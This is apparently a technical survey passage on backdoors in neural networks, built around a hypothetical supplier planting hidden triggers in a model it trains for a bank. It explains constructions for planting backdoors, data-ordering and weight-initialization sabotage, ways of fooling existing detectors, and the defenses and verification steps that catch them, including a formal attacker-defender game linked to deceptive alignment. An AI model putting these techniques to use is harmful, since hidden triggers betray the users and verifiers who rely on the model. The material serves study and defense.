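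$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} = O\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}\log\frac{n}{m} + e^{-\Omega(m)}}\right)$$

Snoogle trains a network on top of this matrix with the honest procedure and gives it to the bank. This training cannot increase the distance, so the bound also applies to the finished model, including all its weights.

The bound is tight up to the logarithm, because a simple test achieves an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. The bank adds up the squares of all the matrix entries. Planting the backdoor forces each row's component in one direction to nearly zero, which lowers that row's sum by about 1 and the total by about $m$. For an honest 256 by 784 matrix, the total averages 200,704 with a standard deviation of about 634. For a backdoored one, the average is about 256 lower. Someone who sees one matrix and guesses from this total will be right about 58% of the time.

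The 2026 backdoor is better hidden than the 2022 one in one respect but less well hidden in another. No amount of computation improves the odds beyond the bound, but the efficient test's advantage falls only as a power of the network's size. The strict cryptographic standard, which the 2022 theorem meets under its assumption, requires every efficient test's advantage to shrink faster than that. The difference matters if Snoogle plants backdoors in many models, because the pooled sum of squares across 100 independently planted first layers of this size would give the right answer about 98% of the time.

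### How much the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio. They divide the smallest output difference that any efficient outsider can reach by the largest one that the keyholder gets from adding the key. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder a power that others lack. The 2022 Fourier backdoor has a strength below 1. For a network with $d$ layers, their theorem guarantees a strength of at least

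$$\Omega\left(\frac{\alpha^d \cdot 2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\; m^{1/2+\varepsilon}\;\gamma^{d-1}}\right)$$

for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Here $\alpha$ is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative numbers. The number $\gamma$ limits how unevenly each later weight matrix stretches different directions: it is the largest allowed ratio between the greatest and the least stretch.

The factor $2^{n/m}$ dominates when the first layer compresses strongly. With a million inputs, 1,000 rows, 32 layers, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 2$, it is about $10^{301}$. The leaky ReLUs reduce the strength by a factor of $10^{64}$ and the other terms reduce it far less, so it remains above $10^{200}$, ignoring the unspecified constant. For this layer, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.03. Stronger compression improves both the hiding and the key because it lowers $\sqrt{m/n}$ and raises $2^{n/m}$.

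For the claim about outsiders, Bogdanov and colleagues need to assume that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors, and it is as hard as certain worst-case lattice problems. The 2022 theorem relies on a lattice assumption to hide the backdoor, but here the backdoor is hidden unconditionally. A fast algorithm for lattice problems would therefore not make the backdoor in Snoogle's matrix easier to detect, but it might let outsiders find collisions as good as Snoogle's.

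### The Fashion-MNIST model and its missing guarantee

As a demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The network computes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar pictures close together. They chose embeddings because a classifier with ten outputs would need a compressing layer near the end. The network's first layer is a frozen 256 by 784 matrix. A penalty during training keeps the later matrices from stretching some directions much more than others.

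A linear classifier on top of these embeddings reaches about 89% accuracy, while purely linear models reach at most about 84%. The constraints therefore still allow useful learning, at least on an easy task. To make the key visible, the team added a scaled-up version of it to a picture of an ankle boot. They first made the pictures grayer to keep every pixel within the permitted range, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. The altered boot's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was.

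For this layer, $\sqrt{m/n} = \sqrt{256/784} \approx 0.57$. The theorem's bound also contains a logarithm and an unspecified constant, so it doesn't establish that the planted and honest models are close at this size. Even if the distance were exactly 0.57, a sufficiently powerful observer could guess correctly up to 78% of the time. The sum-of-squares test shows the distance is at least about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a concrete estimate to future work. Reducing $\sqrt{m/n}$ to 0.01 would require 10,000 inputs for every row.

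The guarantee about strength is empty at this size as well. With $n/m \approx 3.06$, the factor $2^{n/m}$ is only about 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{nm} = 448$ gives about 0.02, even before the cost of the later layers. A direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. If $\kappa$ is much below 0.15, honest matrices almost never contain a vector as good as Snoogle's key, and an unlimited search could expose the planting. At $\kappa = 0.15$, adding the key changes the first layer's output by about 39. An outsider who raises a single pixel by 1 changes it by about 16, and so already has a closer collision by the theorem's measure. (Relative to the size of the change in the input, the key is still better.)

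### Strong keys and computational hiding

A second set of experiments tested whether efficient algorithms can match a planted key. The matrices had 100 columns and between 10 and 30 rows, and the planted key was all $+1$s. The table compares the length of $Az$ for the planted key with the best results of three algorithms. The first changes only one input number, the one corresponding to the shortest column of the matrix. The other two come from earlier work on this problem and had 100 attempts each.

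| Rows | Planted key | Shortest column | Algorithm "Cool" | Rounded exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Even the best of these results is about 200 to 400 million times longer than the planted one. Bogdanov and colleagues estimate the strength at roughly $10^9$, far more than the theorem guarantees.

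The strong backdoors in the table are at best computationally hidden, not statistically hidden. A strength of $10^9$ corresponds to $\kappa \approx 10^{-9}$, far below $2^{-n/m}$, which is about 0.001 for 10 rows and 100 columns. The chance that an honest matrix of that size contains such a good sign vector is below 1 in $10^{60}$, so someone able to try all $2^{100}$ sign vectors could identify the planted matrix almost with certainty. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that very small $\kappa$ destroys statistical indistinguishability. They think it plausible that no efficient test can distinguish planted matrices from honest ones, but they have no proof.

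Efficient algorithms also limit how small $\kappa$ can be. The LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, recovers the planted key when $\kappa$ is extremely small. In tests with up to 50 columns and a ratio $n/m$ of 10/3, it failed whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to stop LLL in larger matrices for any $\kappa$, but this is a guess about particular software, and a defender could use more precise arithmetic.

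They also applied the standard D'Agostino–Pearson normality test to a 100 by 30 planted matrix. Every row had a p-value above 0.1, so the test found no sign of tampering. This is weak evidence, because the test measures the skewness and tail heaviness of each row, whereas Snoogle alters one weighted sum of the row's entries. With an all-ones key, every row adds up to almost exactly zero. Simple addition would reveal this, but the test misses it because it subtracts the mean first. A random secret key would not leave such an obvious trace.

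### Sparse Backdoor: editing a finished classifier

Two papers from May 2026 try to apply the 2022 ideas to image classifiers used in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called Sparse Backdoor, which takes an already trained classifier and edits only the fully connected layers at the end.

The attacker first searches for a faint pattern of pixels that pushes the network's internal features in a chosen direction $s$. Then the attacker changes the weights $w$ that feed selected neurons:

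$$\tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s$$

The random number $\xi$ makes the neuron respond to the pattern. The vector $\eta$ is random noise meant to hide the change. If there are several fully connected layers, the neurons with the largest positive $\xi$ carry the signal to the next layer. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest $\xi$ to the class that the backdoor should produce.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the architecture. On traffic signs, it worked on 61% to 75%. The edit barely changed a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 (97.5% before, 97.3% after), but it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, from 86.8% to 78.3%. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from clean ones. One of them, UNICORN, reached 0.5 in two of the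 nine settings. These figures are rough because each setting had only ten pairs of models.

The undetectability proof relies on sparse PCA, as the 2022 ReLU construction did, so it offers only computational hiding. It compares the backdoored model with the original plus the noise $\eta$, not with the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair because the noisy model makes essentially the same predictions as the original and any sound detector must classify it as clean. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that no natural training process produces such a reference model. The objection especially matters to a bank that wants to verify training, because adding noise to the finished weights already departs from the agreed procedure.

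The proof also doesn't cover the models in the experiments. It requires the ratio of the variance of $\xi$ to the variance of each entry of $\eta$ to be small compared with $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$, where $k$ is the number of nonzero entries in $s$, $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer and $t$ is the number of edited neurons. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this expression is about 17, while Choudhary and colleagues report a ratio of at least 9,200. They reply that the ratio relative to $k$ does not grow systematically with $d$, but that trend is weak evidence about any particular network.

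At these values, a defender who has the original weights can easily detect the edit, although the theorem is supposed to hold even against someone who knows those weights. Subtracting the original weights leaves $\eta$ in the noisy model and $\eta + \xi s$ in the backdoored one. In the ResNet-18 models, the squared length of $\eta + \xi s$ is on average about 19 to 51 times that of $\eta$. For defenders who lack the original weights, the only evidence that Sparse Backdoor is hard to detect comes from the three detectors.

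### Backdoor channels in latent space

Eggen and colleagues use directions that the network learns by itself. Before training, the attacker inserts an extra layer just before the output layer. After normal training, the attacker finds the direction in this extra layer that best separates two classes, say ships and trucks, and keeps only its largest entries. The attacker then stretches the layer's weights along that direction and merges the layer into the output layer, so the delivered network has the standard architecture. Then they search for a faint image pattern that pushes pictures of ships along the stretched direction.

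Across 16 combinations of model, dataset and class pair, the pattern succeeded on 85% to 100% of images. Part of this success doesn't come from the backdoor. The same pattern made a clean vision transformer mistake cars for trucks 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the backdoored one. In other cases the success came entirely from the edit, which raised the rate from 0% to 89% for one pair of blood cell types. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, did not identify the target class in any of the 16 cases by the experiment's criterion.

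There is no proof that this edit is undetectable. Eggen and colleagues conjecture only that no practical test can recognize it when the defender has no clean model and cannot train one. They argue that trained weights already contain strong directions, so one more arouses little suspicion. A proof would need a mathematical description of what trained weights look like, which nobody has.

### What a replay would expose

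Whether re-running the training helps depends on when the attacker intervenes. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker plants the matrix before the first training step, so a replay that starts from that matrix will match the original run, as with the 2022 backdoor. The attacker could not plant the matrix if it had to be derived from a seed that somebody else chose.

Sparse Backdoor modifies the classifier after training, so a faithful replay would produce the original classifier, whose fully connected layers would differ from those the bank received. Replay would also reveal a mismatch with latent-space channels. Even if Snoogle declared the extra layer and the merging step, the stretching between them would produce different output weights. In both cases, the replay must run to the end, and the bank must compare the result with the model it deploys. This comparison doesn't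 require the bank to recognize a backdoor, so the hardness of sparse PCA doesn't protect Snoogle.

Replaying a later training run doesn't help if its declared starting point is the edited classifier, though the further training may weaken the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues tested this by training further on clean data equal to 1% of the training set. On street-number photographs, this cut the trigger's success on ResNet-18 from 80% to 3%, but on CIFAR-10 the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on two of the three architectures after 20 passes.

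## Seeds, initial weights and data order when every layer is trained

The undetectability proofs for the 2022 and 2026 constructions need a random layer that stays frozen. In most networks, training changes every layer, so Snoogle would have to influence the run mainly through the initial weights and the order of the data. Experiments show that tampering with either can ruin a model, and that a biased choice of clean examples can plant a trigger. None of these attacks comes with a proof that it is undetectable.

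### Putting clean data in a harmful order

The same batches in a different order produce a different model, because each training step starts from the weights that the earlier steps left behind. Write $L_j$ for the error on batch $j$. For a small step size $\eta$, one pass over the data (an epoch) takes the weights from $w_1$ to

$$w_{N+1} \approx w_1 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(w_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(w_1)\,\nabla L_k(w_1)$$

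The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum includes only the pairs in which batch $k$ came before batch $j$, so it depends on the order. If the trainer shuffles honestly, this term is random, but an attacker can search for an order that makes it harmful.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who controls the software that feeds batches to the model but does not change the data. The double sum takes a lot of computation, so the attacker sorts examples or batches by the model's current error on them. An attacker who cannot see the model trains a small substitute on the same batches and uses the substitute's errors.

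On CIFAR-10, reordering whole batches lowered ResNet-18's test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. The attacker left the first epoch alone to collect the data. Reordering individual images after that, which changes what each batch contains, reduced the model to about the level of random guessing in almost every epoch.

When reordering whole batches, the attacker kept reusing data from the first epoch, and this reuse probably caused most of the accuracy loss. Accuracy on the training data rose above 99%, a sign of overfitting. With freshly sampled data in every epoch, reordering whole batches lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Rearranging individual images still ruined the model's accuracy with fresh data, but Snoogle gains little from that because the model would fail the bank's ordinary accuracy test.

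### Clean batches that imitate poisoned ones

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by training the model on poisoned examples, such as pictures that carry a trigger pattern and the label the attacker wants. These examples affect the model only through their gradients, and the gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients. A batch of clean examples with nearly the same average gradient will therefore change the weights in nearly the same way.

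Suppose a network has two weights and a poisoned example has the gradient $(1, -2)$. Two clean examples with gradients $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, -3)$ average to exactly $(1, -2)$, so training on this pair has the same effect as training on the poisoned example. In general, the attacker looks for a clean batch $X$ that makes

$$\big\|\nabla L(\hat X) - \nabla L(X)\big\|$$

small, where $\hat X$ is a poisoned batch that the model never sees.

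Shumailov and colleagues argue that the attacker can do this if the gradients of the clean data vary in every direction. Their own experiment can't meet this condition, because VGG16, the image network they attacked, has millions of weights, and so millions of directions, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The attacker can only get a rough match, and experiments are needed to find out whether that is good enough.

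They trained VGG16 normally for ten epochs and then fed it batches chosen this way. One trigger was a flag-like pattern across the whole picture, and the other was nine white lines. The table shows how often adding a trigger to a test image produced the attacker's chosen class.

| Training | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Poisoned images | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
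| Chosen clean images, flag, attacker sees the model | 91% | 77% | 69% |
| Chosen clean images, flag, attacker uses a substitute | 56% | 49% | 68% |
| Chosen clean images, lines, attacker sees the model | 34% | 25% | 22% |
| Chosen clean images, lines, attacker uses a substitute | 18% | 17% | 16% |

Accuracy on normal images stayed within about two points of honest training, so the bank would not detect the change by testing accuracy. The flag trigger worked well when the attacker could see the model and the batches were small, while the lines trigger had little effect. The flag's success still varied a lot between target classes, with a standard deviation of 13 points even in the best setting. Both triggers alter 30% of the image, so a person would probably notice them.

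These backdoors also require the attacker to repeat some images and leave others out, whereas an honest shuffle uses every image once per epoch. A bank with an accurate record of the batches could detect this by counting how often each image appears, without knowing the trigger. The attacker also has to choose each batch based on the current weights, or those of a substitute model, which is impossible if a seed picked by someone else already fixes the order. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

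There is little follow-up work on data order. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched for an opening sequence of examples that pushes one layer's weights down, so that its ReLU neurons output zero and stop learning. They placed 100 chosen images at the start of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for normal training. Each figure comes from a single run, and 50 chosen images did less harm than 20, so some of the difference may be chance.

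The same team did much more damage by adding 200 synthetic images, all with the same label. This left most models at around 86–88%, even though the learner shuffled the data honestly and drew its own initial weights.

An attacker can also exploit random augmentation. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) hid three backdoor attacks in the code that transforms training images, so the stored dataset stays clean. Replaying the training with a trusted copy of that code would expose the tampering, but if the replay loaded the same malicious library, it would match the original run and the tampering would go undetected.

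### Initial weights that switch neurons off

Snoogle could also manipulate the initial weights. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) took honestly drawn initial weights and only rearranged them within each layer. This leaves the histogram of the weights unchanged, and so also their average and variance.

The attack relies on the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero. It works on two consecutive layers whose inputs are positive, as pixel values are. The attacker gathers the first layer's negative weights in half of its neurons, so those neurons almost always output zero. The attacker then puts the second layer's negative weights on the connections from the neurons that are still active. Almost every output of the second layer is then zero, and training cannot repair the network, because a neuron that outputs zero on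 every example has a zero gradient.

A network that learned nothing would arouse suspicion, so the attacker leaves a few neurons alive. This held accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to around 50% even after 300 epochs of training, compared with over 90% for untampered initial weights. Ten or twelve live neurons were enough for normal accuracy on simple images. A softer version of the attack gave the attacker much less control. Depending on the attack's strength and the random draw, fully connected networks either failed completely or reached normal accuracy after a delay.

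This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, since nobody holds a key. A verifier who looks at how the weights are arranged can easily detect it. In the rigged first layer, about half of the neurons have only negative weights, while a neuron with 784 honestly drawn weights has a $2^{-784}$ chance of this. Snoogle could not find such an arrangement by trying seeds. By Grosse and colleagues' formula, even a 10 by 10 layer would split its small and large weights this way only about once in $10^{29}$ draws, and there are only four billion 32-bit seeds.

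Users who don't suspect the initial weights may never check them. Grosse and colleagues read the answers to 115 questions on programming forums about failing neural networks. Only four contained advice that could have exposed the attack.

### A tampered generator after training

When Dahiya and colleagues altered a popular generator in 2023, they knew of only two earlier attacks that exploited randomness in machine learning: the batch attacks and the augmentation attacks. Their own attack doesn't touch training. It targets randomized smoothing, a procedure that adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most frequent answer. If the top answer comes up with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, then no change to the input shorter than

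$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius $R$ is about 0.32. If the noise covers too little of the area around the input, the top answer might come up 99.9% of the time and the runner-up 0.1%. The radius would then be about 0.77, and the certificate would be false. The most effective version of the attack, in which the generator produced only positive noise, more than doubled the certified radius for 18% of the images on which the honest and tampered procedures agreed. The factor of 81 was the most extreme case.

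Goldwasser and colleagues propose similar noise averaging as a defense against backdoors whose keys change the input only slightly. A bank that relies on this defense therefore needs trustworthy random numbers when it uses the model, even if somebody has verified every step of training.

### Persistence to gradient descent

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor might try to destroy it by training the delivered network a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent for a given loss (the error measure that training is meant to reduce) if the gradient of that loss is zero at its current weights. Gradient descent on that loss then never changes the network. They prove that anyone can turn any network into a persistent one that gives exactly the same answers, with one more layer and about three times the size.

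The method combines three copies of the network by majority vote. Each component of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight. That change can affect only one copy, and the other two still form a majority, so the output stays the same and the component is zero. The voting neuron's threshold can also move from 3/2 to any value between 0 and 3 without changing the output, because the three copies always agree.

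The proof assumes that the copies output exactly 0 or 1, but ordinary networks usually produce graded scores before picking an answer. It also assumes that the loss depends only on the network's answers. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would still move the weights, though not necessarily enough to change any answers.

Most natural versions of the signature backdoor persist through further training even without this rewriting. Ordinary training examples don't contain valid signatures, so the signature check never activates and its weights get no gradient. This is strong evidence that further training is not a general way to remove backdoors, because training data that never triggers a behavior provides no gradient to correct it.

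But anyone who inspects the rewritten network will find three identical copies and a vote, which no honest run of the agreed procedure would produce. Even a bank that never looks at the structure would become suspicious when it tried to train the network further and no weight changed. Snoogle also couldn't rewrite the network before training, because a network whose gradients are all zero never learns. The theorem is about finished networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in ordinary random initial weights would survive training.

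### Would a backdoor in the initial weights survive?

The backdoor would stay hidden even if every layer were trained, because a tester could always run the honest training itself. It is unclear whether the backdoor's key would still work.

The Fourier key works only if each neuron's weights have a precise relation to it. For an input of a million numbers, each neuron's list of weights has a length of about 1,000, and the key in the earlier example has a length of about 63. Suppose training moves the list by 4, or 0.4% of its length, in a direction unrelated to the key. The half turn that should reverse the neuron's sign is then typically off by a quarter turn, and the key stops working.

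The keys of Bogdanov and colleagues are also delicate, because they have to cancel almost exactly against every row of the first layer. If training moves a row in a direction unrelated to the key, the product of the two typically changes by about the distance moved, and it takes less movement to spoil a stronger key.

The 2022 ReLU backdoor should tolerate small changes to the weights better, because it needs only some extra spread in a secret direction. But it also needs an output that simply averages the neurons. Once training sets the output weights, larger neuron values no longer change the answer predictably. Eggen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing their direction after training. They don't replace a layer's learned weights with fresh noise, because that would break the layer's connection to the rest of the network.

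The best evidence that rigged initial weights can outlast training is the sabotage by Grosse and colleagues, which still limited accuracy after hundreds of epochs. It lasted because the dead neurons received no gradient, and many networks recovered from the softer attack. Two less direct findings also suggest that initial weights matter. Models that share an initialization can pass traits to each other through seemingly unrelated data. Very wide networks can also learn while each neuron's weights barely change, which would help preserve a backdoor key that larger changes would destroy.

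None of these experiments planted a working trigger through the initial weights alone. The 91% success with the flag pattern is the strongest result for a network with every layer trained, and in that experiment the attacker intervened during the training run.

Snoogle can find out more easily than the bank whether a planted key has survived training, because it can try the key on a few inputs. If the key fails, Snoogle can start again with new rigged weights. Each retry requires a full training run, and the undetectability argument doesn't cover models selected this way. For example, their weights might have moved unusually little during training, which a bank with a copy of the initial weights could measure.

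## A formal game between a backdoor attacker and a defender, 2024

Even if the bank cannot tell whether a network contains a backdoor, it might be able to tell whether a particular loan application triggers one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task as a game. The defender has no record of the training run and knows only what class of functions the model belongs to, such as decision trees of a limited size.

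### The moves of the game

Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of functions that output 0 or 1 on $n$-bit inputs. Both players know the class, and the attacker also knows the defender's method.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
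4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which it is.

Guessing wins half the time. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it would take two functions that agree on almost all inputs and pick an input on which they differ. The defender could not tell which function was the original. Drawing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry, provided the attacker has already committed to $f$.

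A class of very simple loan classifiers shows why the order matters. Each classifier approves exactly one possible application and rejects all others, and $\mathcal D$ is uniform. If the attacker could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$, it could make $f$ approve only $x^*$ and $f^*$ approve only some other random application. With or without the backdoor, the defender would receive a classifier that approves one random application, together with a different random application that it rejects, so no method could do better than guessing.

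Under the actual rules, the attacker chooses $f$ first, so $f$ almost certainly rejects the random trigger and $f^*$ must approve it. The defender can report a backdoor whenever the classifier approves the given application, because an honest classifier would almost never approve a random one.

### VC dimension and the voting defense

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class outputs exactly those values. The VC dimension $V$ is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

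For example, $V = 1$ for the rules that approve every loan up to some cutoff. The cutoff can be set to approve or reject any single amount, but no cutoff approves the larger of two amounts and rejects the smaller. If each rule may also make one exception, $V$ rises to 3.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(V\varepsilon)\right)$$

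where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Their defense wins with probability at least $1-15V\varepsilon$, and no defense can guarantee more than $1-\tfrac12(V-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these figures are above one half.

The defense tries to predict the original function's output on the given input. It learns a function from random inputs labeled by the model it received, then repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the learned functions disagree with the model on the given input, the defense flags that input.

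Suppose loan amounts are whole numbers from 1 to 10,000, all equally likely, and the original rule approves amounts up to 5,000. The randomly drawn trigger is 7,312, and the attacker adds one exception to approve it, so $\varepsilon = 1/10{,}000$. The defender draws about 2,000 random amounts, runs the model on them and fits the simplest rule that matches the results. At least 80% of such samples miss 7,312, and the relearned rule then rejects that amount. If the defender repeats this 51 times and takes a majority vote, the chance that most samples include the trigger is below 1 in 10,000. If the defender instead receives the original rule and a random amount, the vote is likely to be wrong only for the few amounts closest to the cutoff.

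The sample has to be large enough to learn the original function but small enough to probably miss the inputs that the attacker changed. The proof uses samples of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs. If the class is too flexible for samples of this size, no defense works, because the attacker can concentrate $\mathcal D$ on a shattered set, give its inputs random answers and flip only the trigger's answer. The defender can't distinguish the flipped answer from the other random ones.

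A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch when it is used, although random testing in advance is less likely to find it. For neural networks, the VC dimension $V$ is similar to the number of weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work. If $V$ is a billion, the guarantee is better than guessing only when the backdoor affects fewer than about one in 30 billion inputs. Relearning such a network dozens of times would also take far more computation than the original training.

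### Obfuscated circuits defeat efficient defenders

The general prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense, meaning that a fast algorithm can, with high probability, find a nearly correct function from random examples. For these classes, voting gives an efficient defense whenever $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$.

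Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its outputs, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish the rewritten versions of two equivalent programs of the same size.

The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key $K$ to give each input an answer that looks like a coin flip. After seeing the trigger $x^*$, the attacker "punctures" the key at that input. The punctured key still gives the original answer for every other input but reveals nothing about the answer at $x^*$. The attacker then obfuscates a program that uses the punctured key for every other input and returns the opposite of the original answer at $x^*$.

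The proof that the defender fails uses a third program, which has the punctured key and the correct answer at $x^*$. This program behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program only in one stored bit, and an efficient defender cannot tell whether that bit is correct because the punctured key doesn't reveal the correct value. The defender's chance of winning is therefore only negligibly above one half.

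A defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time, since these functions differ on just one of $2^n$ inputs. The obstacle is purely computational, and a small piece of information about how the attacker built the function, the original key $K$, would remove it. With $K$, the defender could compute the correct answer at $x^*$ and compare it with the function's output.

### Decision trees are easier to defend than to learn

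A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, with each choice of bit depending on the values of the earlier ones, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. For trees with at most $s$ leaves and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the number $D$ of different input bits the tree checks on the way to the leaf. The defender raises the alarm when $2^{-D} \le \delta/s$.

With 1,000 leaves and $\delta = 0.01$, the threshold for raising the alarm is 17 bits. A random input reaches any particular leaf that deep with probability below 1 in 100,000, so across all 1,000 leaves, the probability that an honest tree causes a false alarm is below 1%.

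A backdoored tree must have such deep leaves. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so these inputs can make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. If the trigger's leaf were shallow in both trees, the two leaves would share more inputs than that. Since the original tree usually sends a random trigger to a shallow leaf, the backdoored tree has to send it to a deep one. The proof requires $\varepsilon < \delta^2/s^2$, which is one in ten billion here.

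This defense takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no random examples, whereas any learning algorithm needs many. But Christiano and colleagues have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable and provably not efficiently learnable. They also don't know how far such structural checks extend. They describe a logical formula with a backdoor at a single input, in which every gate receives each combination of input values at least one time in eight, so looking for unusual activity at individual gates would miss the backdoor.

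### Tampered first layers break the rules

The defender receives the full description of a function, one input, the function's output on that input, and the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. It can also draw random inputs from $\mathcal D$, labeled by the function it received. It gets no training algorithm, training data or random seed. The game involves no training, since the attacker picks both functions directly.

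Snoogle's Fourier backdoor doesn't follow the game's rule that triggers are drawn at random from $\mathcal D$. Snoogle chooses a key before training, and adding that key to any input, even a randomly drawn one, makes a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare under the data distribution for the backdoor to stay hidden, so a random draw from $\mathcal D$ would almost never produce one.

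The limit on disagreement doesn't fit either. Every valid input has a triggered version, so an enormous number of inputs are affected, even though they are rare in the data. Snoogle also trains a single network from rigged random numbers rather than changing a clean function $f$ into $f^*$. A network trained from unrigged random numbers would probably disagree with it on many ordinary inputs too, just as two unrigged networks would disagree with each other.

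The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues fits the game even less well. Someone with its key can produce pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs, and neither output has to be wrong. Even if the game is extended to functions with numerical outputs, the attacker must make the output at the trigger differ substantially from the original function's.

The theorems therefore neither guarantee a defense against these two backdoors nor rule one out. Voting would probably work badly against the Fourier key. The key moves an input a distance of at least 2, where the Gaussian kernel is about $e^{-79}$. Unless other ordinary inputs lie close to the triggered input, a network relearned from ordinary inputs has learned almost nothing about it, and its answer on that input is close to random. The bank might notice that the relearned networks disagree, but this would only show that the input is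 unusual.

Goldwasser and colleagues' noise averaging is better suited to this backdoor, and it doesn't require knowing the function class. But the bank needs to know an upper limit on how much the key changes an input. If Snoogle knows the noise level, it can use a larger key. The bank could add more noise, but that would make the answers to ordinary applications less accurate.

### What the learning algorithm adds

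Suppose the bank also knows the training algorithm. It can then train honest models and compare them with Snoogle's, but the definition of undetectability already accounts for such tests. For the Fourier backdoor, any efficient test that catches 90% of tampered networks must also flag almost 90% of honest ones. For the 2026 construction, if the total variation distance is 0.1, any test that catches 90% of tampered models must also flag at least 80% of honest ones, even with unlimited computing power.

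The bank can still use the algorithm to replace the model. It could draw a new first layer with its own random numbers and retrain the rest, and Snoogle's key would then have no special effect. This may be practical for random Fourier features, where only the output weights need training. For a deep network, the bank would have to do most of the work it wanted to outsource. Christiano and colleagues also point to 2024 work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others on removing backdoors without detecting them. The efficient methods in that work for repairing a whole model cover a special class of functions, called "Fourier-heavy" functions.

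Knowing the algorithm is far more useful to the defender when the attacker can only poison the labels of training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the defender can then reconstruct the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. The attacker has to teach the model this rule through labeled examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples from the same distribution can run the same training procedure and learn the rule equally well. The attacker can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

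Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one experiment, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85–93%. A second rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, reduced modulo 1,024. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on this rule, although the attackers' models had memorized most of their training examples.

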